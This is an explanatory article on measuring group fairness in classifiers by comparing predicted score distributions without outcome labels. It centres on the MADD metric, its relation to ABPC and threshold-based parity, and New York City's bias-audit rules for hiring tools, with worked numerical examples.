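# Measuring fairness by comparing the predicted probabilities of groups, without using accuracy

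## Scores, groups and three criteria of fairness

A fairness metric is a number that expresses how much the output of a predictive model differs between groups, for example between women and men, or between students with and without a disability. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 conference tutorial whose title mentions 21 definitions of fairness, and the number has grown since. Many of these metrics compare mistakes, such as whether a model wrongly predicts failure more often for one group than for another, which requires knowing who actually failed. A smaller family of metrics compares predicted probabilities without using the actual outcomes. These probabilities are the numbers between 0 and 1 that many classifiers compute before anyone makes a decision. One member of this family is the Model Absolute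 Density Distance (MADD), which comes from research on predicting student success.

### From a person's data to a decision

A classifier is a program that predicts which class a case belongs to, usually one of two. Verger, Lallé and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, trained classifiers to predict whether students of the Open University, a British distance-learning university, would pass a course. They used eight facts about each student, called features: gender, age, declared disability, highest previous education, a poverty index for the student's area, number of earlier attempts at the course, credits being taken, and number of clicks on the online course material. The label is the student's recorded result, coded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier to bring its predictions close to the labels of past students. The trained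 classifier can then predict a new student's result from the features alone.

The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, the probability it assigns to the positive outcome for this person. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, learns a weight for each feature, adds up the weighted features to get a total $z$, and computes the score as $R = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88.

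To get from scores to decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold $t$. Everyone whose score is at or above it receives the positive decision:

$$\hat{Y} = 1 \text{ if } R \geq t, \text{ and } \hat{Y} = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A threshold of one half is common, and it is the best choice if the scores estimate the true probabilities and both kinds of error are equally bad (*Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, 2026). If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, a lower threshold makes sense. Thresholds also change for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) mentions colleges, whose places and applicants vary from year to year, and doctors, who may adjust the threshold for a diagnosis according to a patient's family history.

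The sensitive attribute, $S$, is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as gender or disability. A group's decision rate is the share of its members who receive the positive decision. "Positive" is a technical term and doesn't mean good, so the positive outcome in a hospital can be death.

### The shape of a group's scores

A histogram shows how scores are distributed within a group. In a group of ten students, for example, one might have a score of 0.1, two 0.3, four 0.5, two 0.7 and one 0.9. The histogram marks these five scores along a horizontal line, and the bar over each score is as tall as the share of the group that has it. The bar heights here are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so a real histogram sorts them into bins, say from 0.4 up to 0.5, and each bar gives the share of the group in one bin.

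With thousands of students and ever narrower bins, a suitably scaled histogram approaches a smooth curve called the density. The area under the curve between two scores, not its height, gives the share of students in that range. The total area is 1, so the curve can rise well above 1 where many scores are close together. For example, if a group's scores were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, with none elsewhere, the density would have a height of 5 across that range, which is 0.2 wide.

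The cumulative distribution, $F(t)$, is the share of the group whose score is at or below $t$. For the ten students, it starts at 0 and rises in steps to 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1. It is the most convenient of the three pictures for studying decisions, because the decision rate at a threshold $t$ is $1 - F(t)$, as long as nobody's score is exactly $t$. At a threshold of 0.6, $F(0.6) = 0.7$, so 0.3 of the group receives the positive decision.

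The ten students can represent a group of any size with the same proportions. We call this group A and compare it with two other invented groups.

| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.68 |
| Group C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A group's mean score is the sum of each score multiplied by the proportion of members who have it; for B, this is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.27. Group B's scores are concentrated at the upper end of the scale. Group C has the same mean as A, but six in ten of its members have scores at the two extremes, compared with only two in ten in A.

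### Independence, separation and sufficiency

According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), most of the many metrics for comparing groups come down to three criteria. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, write all three as relations between the score $R$, the sensitive attribute $S$ and the label $Y$. In their formulas, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

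Independence holds when the scores have the same distribution in every group:

$$R \perp S$$

Separation holds when the scores have the same distribution in every group among people with the same label. The students who go on to pass then have one distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to, and the students who go on to fail have another:

$$R \perp S \mid Y$$

Sufficiency holds when, among people with the same score, the share with a positive label is the same in every group. Once the score is known, group membership adds nothing to the prediction:

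$$Y \perp S \mid R$$

The formula for independence does not contain the label $Y$. Castelnovo and colleagues sort metrics by whether they use $Y$. In their overview, demographic parity, which is independence applied to decisions, does not use it, whereas equality of odds (a form of separation) and predictive parity (a form of sufficiency) do. A university can therefore check independence on the day it computes the scores, because it needs only the scores and each student's group. To check separation or sufficiency, it has to wait for the exam results or use those of earlier students.

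One model can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *FAIRMETRICS*, show this with hospital data on 1,776 patients with respiratory failure. They trained a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, on 700 of the patients to predict death within 28 days, and tested it on the others with a threshold of 0.41. The model predicted death for 17% of the women and 8% of the men, so the decisions were not independent of gender. Separation did not hold either. Among the patients who died, the model missed 38% of the women and 62% of the men, and among the survivors it wrongly predicted death for 8% of the women and 3% of the men. The results show no clear violation of sufficiency. Of the patients for whom the model predicted death, 62% of the women and 66% of the men did die, a difference that chance could easily produce. But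 the 95% interval for that difference, −0.21 to 0.13, is wide enough that the real difference could also be sizeable.

Calibration is closely related to sufficiency. A score is calibrated within a group if a share $p$ of the people given score $p$ have a positive label. For example, seven in ten students with a score of 0.7 pass. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, warn that the two conditions are not equivalent. If only half of the students with a score of 0.7 pass in every group, the scores can still satisfy sufficiency, because the pass rate at that score is the same across groups, but they are not calibrated, because that rate is not 70%.

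The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose label is positive, for example the proportion of women who pass. If a group's scores are calibrated, meaning that a share $p$ of the people at each score $p$ have a positive label, then its base rate is the sum of each score times the proportion of the group at that score, which is the mean score. Calibrated scores would therefore imply base rates of 0.5 in group A, 0.68 in B and 0.5 in C. Two groups with different base rates cannot both have calibrated scores and also satisfy independence, because their mean scores differ. Caton and Haas cite the more general result that when base rates differ, independence and sufficiency cannot both hold. Equal base rates do not guarantee independence, since groups A and C could both have calibrated scores and a base rate of 0.5 but very different histograms.

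### One threshold or every threshold

Some authors state these criteria for scores and others for decisions, a habit that *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* puts down to an unclear line between a fair prediction and a fair decision. For independence the choice matters a good deal. Applied to decisions, the criterion is a single equation between two decision rates at one threshold $t$:

$$P(R \geq t \mid S = a) = P(R \geq t \mid S = b)$$

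*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) calls the condition on the whole score, $R \perp S$, strong demographic parity. This condition implies the equation above at every threshold, provided the same threshold applies to all groups, because groups with the same score distribution have the same share of members above any threshold. Conversely, if the decision rates agree at every threshold $t$, the groups have the same cumulative distribution function and therefore the same score distribution.

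From a single threshold it does not run backwards. The decision rates of the three invented groups are these:

| Threshold | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Group B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Group C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Someone who compared groups B and C only at 0.8 would find 0.3 in both and report perfect parity. At 0.4 the same scores give 0.9 against 0.6. Han and colleagues make the point with just four people. Two from one group have scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and two from another have 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group receives the positive decision. At 0.6 nobody in the lower-scoring group does, while one of the two in the other group still does, a gap of 0.5. (The paper prints 0.67, which looks like a slip.)

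A single threshold can also exaggerate a small difference in scores. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes two groups whose scores fall just on either side of the threshold. If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 gives decision rates of 0 and 1. If everyone in one group instead scores 0.6 and everyone in the other 0.95, both decision rates are 1 despite the large difference in scores.

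A fairness criterion can also compare groups at a few thresholds, rather than at one or all of them. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) fix a short list of thresholds and require the groups' cumulative distributions to agree at each. They developed the method for regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as a salary, but the idea also applies to scores. The longer the list, the closer the condition comes to identical distributions. They prefer a short list partly because requiring identical distributions can greatly reduce accuracy, and partly because real rules tend to apply at only a few points. For example, European pay-transparency law requires employers to report gaps at the median and the quartiles, and American lending audits compare approval rates at the cutoffs in use. A short list is sensible when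 the cutoffs are known and stable, but less so for the colleges that Han and colleagues consider, which do not know next year's threshold.

A badly chosen threshold can distort the direction of a gap as well as its size. Group B has a higher decision rate than group A at thresholds of both 0.4 (0.9 against 0.7) and 0.6 (0.7 against 0.3), so only the size of the gap changes. Group C has a lower rate than A at 0.4 (0.6 against 0.7) but a higher one at 0.6 (0.4 against 0.3). A common rule of thumb, the 80% rule, treats a selection procedure as suspect when the lower decision rate is less than 0.8 of the higher. For A and C, the ratio is 0.86 at a threshold of 0.4, so an auditor would pass the model with C slightly worse off. At 0.6 the ratio is 0.75, and the auditor would object on behalf of A.

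## Why leave the outcomes out

An auditor who knows which students went on to pass could compare the groups' error rates as well as their scores. There are four arguments for comparing only the scores. Outcome labels can reflect past injustice, equal error rates can hide errors of unequal severity, thresholds change after the audit, and scores are available long before outcomes. The arguments about injustice and timing are reasons to distrust labels or do without them. The arguments about severity and thresholds are mostly reasons not to rely on a single threshold, which a metric can avoid while still using labels.

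### What "independent of predictive performance" means

Verger and colleagues present MADD as a way to analyze models "independently from their predictive performance". MADD sorts the scores into bins and adds up the differences between two groups' proportions in each bin, without using the labels. If we swapped the pass and fail labels in the test data for a finished model with 93% accuracy, its accuracy would fall to 7%, but its MADD would not change. In this sense, MADD and any other metric that compares only scores are independent of performance by definition.

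A model's accuracy can affect its MADD, even though MADD is calculated without using accuracy. A model that gives every student a score of 0.6 has a MADD of 0 but cannot distinguish between students. A model that predicts perfectly gives 1 to everyone who passes and 0 to everyone who fails, so its scores differ between groups whenever their pass rates differ. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) points out that tossing a coin for each defendant in court would satisfy independence.

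Something similar happened in one of the two Open University courses, where naive Bayes had the lowest average MADD. This simple classifier treats the features as unrelated to each other within each class. Its accuracy was 62%, below the baseline of 70%. Verger and colleagues explain that it looked fair partly because it was bad at telling passing students from failing ones on any feature. They recommend MADD only for models that already predict well.

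### Labels that carry past injustice

Suppose that in each of two groups, 70 students out of 100 have learned enough to pass, but the examiners mark the second group harshly and fail 20 of the 70 who should pass. The records show 70 passes in the first group and 50 in the second. A model that reproduces the records exactly makes no errors when judged against them, so it satisfies separation, even though its decision rates are 0.7 and 0.5.

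A better model would predict a pass for all 70 competent students in each group, but it would look worse when compared with the recorded results. It would predict a pass for 20 of the 50 students with a recorded fail in the second group, and for none of the 30 in the first. An auditor who compared error rates would therefore object to the better model and approve the one that copies the examiners, while an auditor who compared decision rates would do the opposite.

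Castelnovo and colleagues call criteria based on error rates "conservative" because a model that predicts the labels perfectly always satisfies them. The same model violates independence unless the groups' base rates are equal. The researchers advise particular care when a label records somebody's judgment, as when a bank trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions.

Verger and colleagues make a version of this argument in a follow-up paper, *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric*. They argue that hidden historical biases may affect results in education, so the label is not always a reliable basis for judging fairness. They designed MADD as an independence criterion for this reason. They also mention that the available features cannot fully explain why students succeed, but this is a weaker reason because a result can be hard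 to predict from eight features and still be correct.

But the records would look exactly the same if the examiners had been fair and only 50 students in the second group had learned enough. The 0.2 gap in decision rates would then reflect a real difference in what the students knew. Telling these two explanations apart requires information beyond the scores, groups and labels.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, state this problem mathematically. They separate what a decision-maker wants to know, such as an applicant's ability, from what she can measure, such as a test score. They describe two assumptions, which they call worldviews, about how the two are related. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements reproduce the real differences between people almost exactly. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the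 same distribution of real ability, so a large gap in the measurements must come from how ability is measured. As an example of suspect measurements, they cite research that found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students.

Friedler and colleagues prove that under the assumption "we're all equal", giving all groups nearly the same distribution of decisions guarantees non-discrimination. They call a process non-discriminatory if, from real ability to decision, it distorts the distances between groups little compared with the distances within them. If two groups are close in both ability and the decisions they receive, the distance between them cannot have changed much. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, so the result covers scores as well as yes-or-no decisions.

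The guarantee does not hold without the assumption. If one group really is more able and biased tests exaggerate its lead, equalizing the decisions removes the real part of the lead along with the false part. Members of the more able group then get worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

Auditors usually cannot check which worldview is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of reoffending. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the recorded rates of reoffending are biased, but nobody can measure the true rates, so an auditor has to make an assumption about them. According to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), the important disagreement is over these assumptions rather than over whether to compare groups or individuals. Someone who trusts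 the records can still compare groups, for example by checking calibration, which allows outcomes to differ between groups when base rates do. In education, *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) favors a label-based criterion for much the same task that MADD was designed for.

"We're all equal" is also ambiguous. It could mean that groups have equal abilities today, or only that they had equal potential at birth, as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) point out in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. They discuss a bank whose records show that women repay loans less often than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men who paid late, which would make the records misleading about who is good at repaying. They call this measurement bias. Or women may find repayment harder because they are more often single parents. Hertweck and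 colleagues call this life's bias, and in this case the records are accurate.

The distinction matters because the argument began with labels that are wrong. If the records understate how well women repay, a bank that corrects for this makes better predictions. If women really repay less often because childcare is unjustly distributed, the records are accurate despite the injustice. Equal lending may still be right, but the missed payments cost money, and somebody has to decide who should bear that cost. Castelnovo and colleagues warn that such policies can also backfire. An employer that hires more people from a group with lower current skills may find that they perform below average, which can strengthen the prejudice the policy was meant to weaken.

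Hertweck and colleagues consider a natural rule for these cases, which requires independence if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust. Applying this rule requires a theory of justice. On some views, for example, reading bedtime stories to children never creates an unjust advantage, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule because they find its conditions neither necessary nor sufficient for requiring independence, so knowing whether a difference is unjust does not settle whether the scores should be equal.

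Other critics hold that equal treatment of groups can hide unfairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes an organization that selects unqualified members of a group so that their failures can later justify discrimination. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, repeat a related worry that a lazy employer could choose carefully in one group and at random in the other. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined two influential papers, including *Fairness Through Awareness*, and found the case against independence "rather weak". These examples show that equal distributions are not enough for fairness, but they don't show that unequal ones are harmless.

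Much of this dispute is about whether to make the scores of two groups match. Measuring the gap commits an auditor to much less, since she can treat a large gap as a reason to find out how the labels were produced. But a label-free metric is a poor test on its own when the labels are trustworthy. The follow-up paper on MADD allows for this by recommending a separation metric when the two groups can acceptably have different histograms.

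### Errors of unequal severity

Verger and colleagues originally developed MADD because a classifier can make errors at similar rates in two groups while the errors do far more harm in one of them. The follow-up paper adds that metrics that compare predictive performance cannot capture this difference in harm.

Suppose groups D and E each have 100 students, of whom 90 pass and 10 fail. With a threshold of 0.5, the model wrongly predicts failure for ten of the students who pass. The table gives the scores, with two alternatives for the students who fail.

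| Students | Score in group D | Score in group E |
|---|---|---|
| 80 who pass | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 who pass, but whom the model fails | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 who fail, case 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 who fail, case 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The error rates are the same in both groups because, in each group, the model wrongly predicts that 10 of the 90 students who pass will fail, and it makes no mistakes about those who fail. But it scores those ten students just below the threshold in group D and almost at the bottom of the scale in group E. This makes no difference if the university acts only on the pass/fail predictions and never moves the threshold, because all twenty students get the same decision. If a tutor sees the scores, or the university later lowers the threshold to 0.4, the ten students in group D are much better off.

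A label-free comparison shows the difference in case 1. A tenth of group D scores 0.45 and a tenth of group E scores 0.05, and neither score occurs in the other group. If the bins are narrow enough to separate these scores, MADD is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

In case 2 only the scores of the failing students change. Both groups now have 80 students at 0.8, ten at 0.45 and ten at 0.05. The distributions are identical, so MADD and every other distance between them are 0. Yet the wrongly failed students have the same scores as before.

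An example of the opposite mistake is just as easy to construct. If the ten students in group E with a score of 0.05 in case 1 really do fail, the scores and the MADD of 0.2 stay the same. But group E then contains no errors, and the only wrongly failed students are in group D.

An auditor has to know who passed to tell which low scores are errors. She should therefore compare the scores of students with the same label, which is separation applied to the whole score. Among the 90 students in each group who pass, MADD is 2/9, or about 0.22, in both cases in the table. Carey and Wu's list of separation metrics includes a simpler metric of this kind, "balance for the positive class". It compares the average scores of people with a positive label, which here are 0.76 in group D and 0.72 in group E.

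So the severity argument is a good reason to look beyond error rates, but it doesn't support leaving out the labels. It is also hard to combine with the argument about injustice, because someone who distrusts the labels can't say which students the model has wrongly failed. Before any results exist, an auditor can at least use a difference like the one in case 1 to decide where to look later.

### Thresholds that change after the audit

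Two groups can have equal decision rates at this year's threshold and different rates at next year's. Groups B and C, for example, have equal rates at 0.8 but not at 0.4. Only identical distributions of predicted probabilities guarantee equal rates at every threshold, so an auditor who does not know which threshold people will use should compare the distributions.

This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't justify leaving out the labels. An auditor can also use labels to compare the groups' errors at every threshold, as ABROCA, a metric from education research, does. Leaving out the labels requires the further premise that groups should have equal decision rates and not just equal error rates. The threshold argument doesn't support that premise, so it needs a separate argument, such as the one about injustice.

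Some distances between distributions reflect differences in decision rates better than others. A group's decision rate depends only on the share of its scores above the threshold. If everyone in one group scores 0.61 and everyone in another scores 0.63, narrow bins separate the groups completely, and MADD takes its maximum value of 2. But their decision rates differ only if the threshold lies between those two scores. A distance based on cumulative distributions reflects this, because it compares the shares of each group on either side of a threshold. If every realistic threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the arrangement of scores below 0.4 doesn't affect any decision, but it can still affect the distance.

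Comparing whole distributions protects the audit against a change of threshold, but not against a change in the people being scored, and the two often happen together. A college that changes its cutoff next year will also have different applicants, whose scores may be distributed differently. Lopez-Paz and colleagues stress that passing a fairness metric on one set of examples gives no information about how a model will do on others.

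### Auditing before the outcomes are known

A company that screens job applicants may need years to learn how well its hires perform, and it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Castelnovo and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where a bank sees repayments only from applicants who got a loan. An auditor needs only the scores and each person's group to look for a gap between the groups' scores, and can do so before the model has affected anyone.

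Outcomes are often available early too, though. Whoever trains a model needs past cases with labels and can set some aside for testing. Verger and colleagues trained their models on 70% of the students and tested them on the other 30%, whose results they already knew. The timing argument is stronger when an outside auditor cannot get the labels, or when a vendor trained the model on a different population. It is also stronger when the missing outcomes are those of rejected people, because waiting will not supply them.

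New York City law requires a label-free comparison. Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has undergone a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

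For tools that produce scores, the rules published by American Legal Publishing require the auditor to find the median score of the full sample, then compute a "scoring rate" for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity. This is the rate at which people in a category score above the sample's median, according to the definition quoted in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023). Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* describes the last step, dividing each category's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio. For example, if groups A and B are the same size, the median of all their scores is 0.6, halfway between 0.5 and 0.7. Their scoring rates are 0.3 and 0.7, so the impact ratio for group A is 0.43.

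This calculation does not use any measure of how well people did the job. An audit normally uses data from the employer's own past use of the tool, according to the National Law Review. If there is too little of this data for a statistically significant audit, the employer may use test data but has to explain why, according to ADP TotalSource (2026). An audit can therefore take place before the employer first uses the tool.

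Small categories can make the ratios unstable. In a sample table in the rules, 7 of the 17 people in one category count toward its rate, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789. If 8 of them counted, the ratio would be about 0.90, above the familiar 0.8 threshold. The rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

The city has done little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). He judged enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found only one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*,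 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit (Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The city has promised improvements, and in early 2026 DLA Piper and RiskTemplate were advising employers to prepare for stricter enforcement.

Even with full compliance, the scoring rate would be a narrow test, because it is the decision rate at a single threshold, the sample median, and few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose that groups F and G are the same size, and that half of group F scores 0.45 and half 0.55, while half of group G scores 0.05 and half 0.95. The median is 0.5 and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1. But an employer that interviewed the top quarter of the applicants would interview only members of group G.

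## The total difference between two score distributions

Groups F and G have the same scoring rate, although no score occurs in both groups. MADD compares the groups along the whole scale instead of at one point. For F and G it is 2, the highest possible value, even with only five bins.

### From scores to MADD

To calculate MADD, an auditor needs a trained model's scores for a set of people, usually the test set, and a record of each person's group. *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness* (Verger, Fan and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up to the original MADD paper, defines the calculation as follows.

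The auditor first separates the scores by group. She then cuts the scale from 0 to 1 into $m$ bins of equal width. A score on the border between two bins goes into the upper one, and the last bin includes 1. In each group she counts the people in each bin and divides by the size of the group, which gives the proportions $d_{0,k}$ and $d_{1,k}$ for bin $k$. Finally she subtracts one proportion from the other in each bin, drops any minus signs, and adds up the results:

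$$\text{MADD} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left| d_{0,k} - d_{1,k} \right|$$

Both groups must have the same bins. If one group's scores run from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0.2 to 0.9, ten bins fitted to each group's own range would have different edges, so the third bar in each histogram would cover different scores. In the original paper, Verger and colleagues round every score to the nearest 0.01, which gives both groups the same 101 bins.

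For the three invented groups, five bins are enough to keep the five scores apart:

| Bin | Group A | Group B | Group C | Difference, A and B | Difference, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
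| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

MADD is 0.8 for both pairs, even though B's mean score is 0.18 higher than A's and C's is the same as A's.

MADD is 0 when every bin contains the same proportion of each group. It is 2 when no bin contains members of both groups, because the sum then counts all of one group and all of the other. Verger and colleagues illustrate the maximum with a model that puts all of one group in a single bin and all of the other in a different bin. The scores don't have to be that concentrated, though. MADD is also 2 when group G's scores are at opposite ends of the scale, as long as no bin contains both groups.

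Since each group's proportions add up to 1, a surplus in some bins comes with an equal deficit in others. Compared with group A, group B has a surplus of 0.4 in the top two bins and a deficit of 0.4 in the bottom three. So 40% of group A would have to move to other bins to match B's histogram, and MADD is twice that share. The remaining 60% is the overlap between the two histograms. The original paper calls the overlap of the smoothed histograms the "fair zone", but that name is too strong. In case 2 above, groups D and E overlapped completely, although the model had given their wrongly failed students very different scores.

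MADD has no reference group, so exchanging the two groups in the formula doesn't change the result. By contrast, New York's impact ratio uses the category with the highest rate as its reference, and according to Verger and colleagues, most comparisons of predictive performance implicitly treat the majority group as the standard. MADD also gives both groups equal weight regardless of their size, because the formula uses proportions. In one of the Open University courses, 8.8% of the students had declared a disability, and this small group has as much influence on the result as the other 91.2%, even though its proportions are less certain.

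MADD compares two groups at a time. When an attribute has more than two categories, the original paper merges them into two. For example, it cuts a deprivation index at 50% to separate students from more and less deprived areas. Han and colleagues instead average their version of the distance over every pair of groups. For A, B and C, the three distances are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the average is 0.73. An average can hide a group whose scores are very different from all the others'. If nine groups have identical scores and a tenth has no score in common with them, nine of the 45 pairs have a distance of 2 and the rest have 0, so the average is only 0.4.

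### The area between two density curves

Han and colleagues published the same distance in the same year as the original MADD paper, under a different name, and neither paper cites the other. Their Area Between Probability density Curves (ABPC) is the area between the density curves $f_0$ and $f_1$ of the two groups:

$$\text{ABPC} = \int_0^1 \left| f_0(x) - f_1(x) \right| dx$$

Mathematicians call this the $L_1$ distance between the densities. An auditor has a list of scores rather than a curve, so she has to estimate it. Han and colleagues do this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve over each person's score and averages these curves within each group:

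$$\tilde{f}(x) = \frac{1}{nh} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - R_i}{h}\right)$$

$R_i$ is the score of person $i$, $n$ is the size of the group, $K$ is the bell-shaped curve and $h$ sets its width. Their code then measures the distance between the two smooth curves at 5,000 points along the scale, although they found that more than 100 points should be accurate enough. The function also takes the labels as input but doesn't use them.

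MADD measures the same area with bars instead of smooth curves. In a histogram drawn as a density, the area of each bar is the proportion of the group in that bin, so a bin of width $h$ has a bar of height $d_k/h$. The two groups' bars differ in height by $|d_{0,k} - d_{1,k}|/h$, so the area between them is $|d_{0,k} - d_{1,k}|$, which is the bin's contribution to MADD. In the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, A's bar has a height of 1 and B's has a height of 2, so the area between them is $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$.

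In the follow-up paper, Verger and colleagues prove that MADD converges to the true $L_1$ distance as both groups grow, provided that the densities are reasonably smooth and the auditor narrows the bins at a suitable rate. MADD and ABPC therefore estimate the same quantity, though they can differ in a finite sample, depending on the bin width or the amount of smoothing. The original paper had already drawn MADD as the area between two smoothed curves, but only as a visual approximation.

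Han and colleagues also call ABPC the total variation distance, a term that usually refers to half of ABPC. The usual definition is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Devroye (1987), in *A Course in Density Estimation*, gives the example that an $L_1$ error of 0.012 means no probability is off by more than 0.006.

For groups A and B, half of MADD is 0.4. The set of scores whose total share differs most between these groups is 0.7 and 0.9, which 70% of group B and 30% of group A have. For A and C, it is the two extremes, 0.1 and 0.9, which 60% of group C and 20% of group A have. The scores at or above any threshold also form a set, so the decision rates of two groups can never differ by more than half the $L_1$ distance between their score distributions.

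### Guessing a person's group from the score

A guessing game helps explain what a value of 0.8 means on a scale from 0 to 2. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and someone picks a person at random from the two groups combined. You know both groups' histograms and the person's score, and you have to guess the person's group. Your best strategy is to name whichever group has the larger proportion of its members at that score.

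With ten people in each group, you would guess that a person is in group A if their score is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and in group B if it is 0.7 or 0.9. This is right for 7 of the 10 people in A and 7 of the 10 in B, a success rate of 70%, compared with 50% for guessing without the score.

The general formula follows from the same strategy. In each bin you are right about the larger of the two proportions, and the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. Over all bins the proportions sum to 2 and the differences sum to MADD, so the larger proportions sum to $1 + \text{MADD}/2$. Each group makes up half of the people, which halves this total:

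$$P(\text{correct guess}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{MADD}}{4}$$

With a MADD of 0 you would guess the group correctly 50% of the time, and with a MADD of 2, 100% of the time. The rate for groups A and C is also 70%, but for them you would guess C at the two extremes and A in the middle.

The formula is for groups of equal size. In the Open University course where 91.2% of the students had not declared a disability, always guessing "no disability" would be right 91.2% of the time without looking at any scores. For unequal groups, the formula instead gives the best achievable average of the two groups' shares of correct guesses. Always guessing "no disability" is right for everyone in one group and no one in the other, an average of 50%.

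*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) reports a MADD on the Open University data of 0.5868 for a model it labels "unfair", 0.3194 for an "unaware" model, and 0.2763 for a model built for counterfactual fairness, the idea that a person should get the same prediction as if they had belonged to the other group. In the guessing game, these values correspond to success rates of 64.7%, 58.0% and 56.9%. The paper describes the first model as "highly biased", citing its MADD and ABROCA. That model's success rate is clearly above the 50% expected by chance, but far too low to identify a person's group reliably from their score. The other two models differ by about one correct guess in 100.

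Verger and colleagues see MADD's fixed range as an advantage because it allows comparisons between datasets. The guessing rate supports this for exact distributions, since a rate of 70% means the same for students as for loan applicants. When the distributions are estimated, the comparison also depends on the number of people in each dataset and the width of the bins.

### What MADD implies about the mean gap

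Two groups can have the same mean and a large MADD, as A and C do, but a small $L_1$ distance guarantees that their means are close. If the distance is 0.8, 40% of one group would need new scores to match the other group's distribution. No score can change by more than 1, the full length of the scale, so the means can differ by at most 0.4. In general, the $L_1$ distance is at least twice the difference in means.

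Han and colleagues prove a bound half as strong, that ABPC is at least as large as the mean gap. Their proof uses the fact that a score $x$ is never greater than 1. Measuring scores from the middle of the scale improves the result. This doesn't affect the mean gap, because subtracting 0.5 from everybody's score lowers both means equally, and no score is more than 0.5 from the middle:

$$\text{mean gap} = \left| \int_0^1 \left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(f_0(x) - f_1(x)\right) dx \right| \leq \frac{1}{2} \int_0^1 \left| f_0(x) - f_1(x) \right| dx$$

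The two sides are equal if every score is 0 or 1. For A and B the bound is loose, since twice the mean gap is 0.36 and MADD is 0.8.

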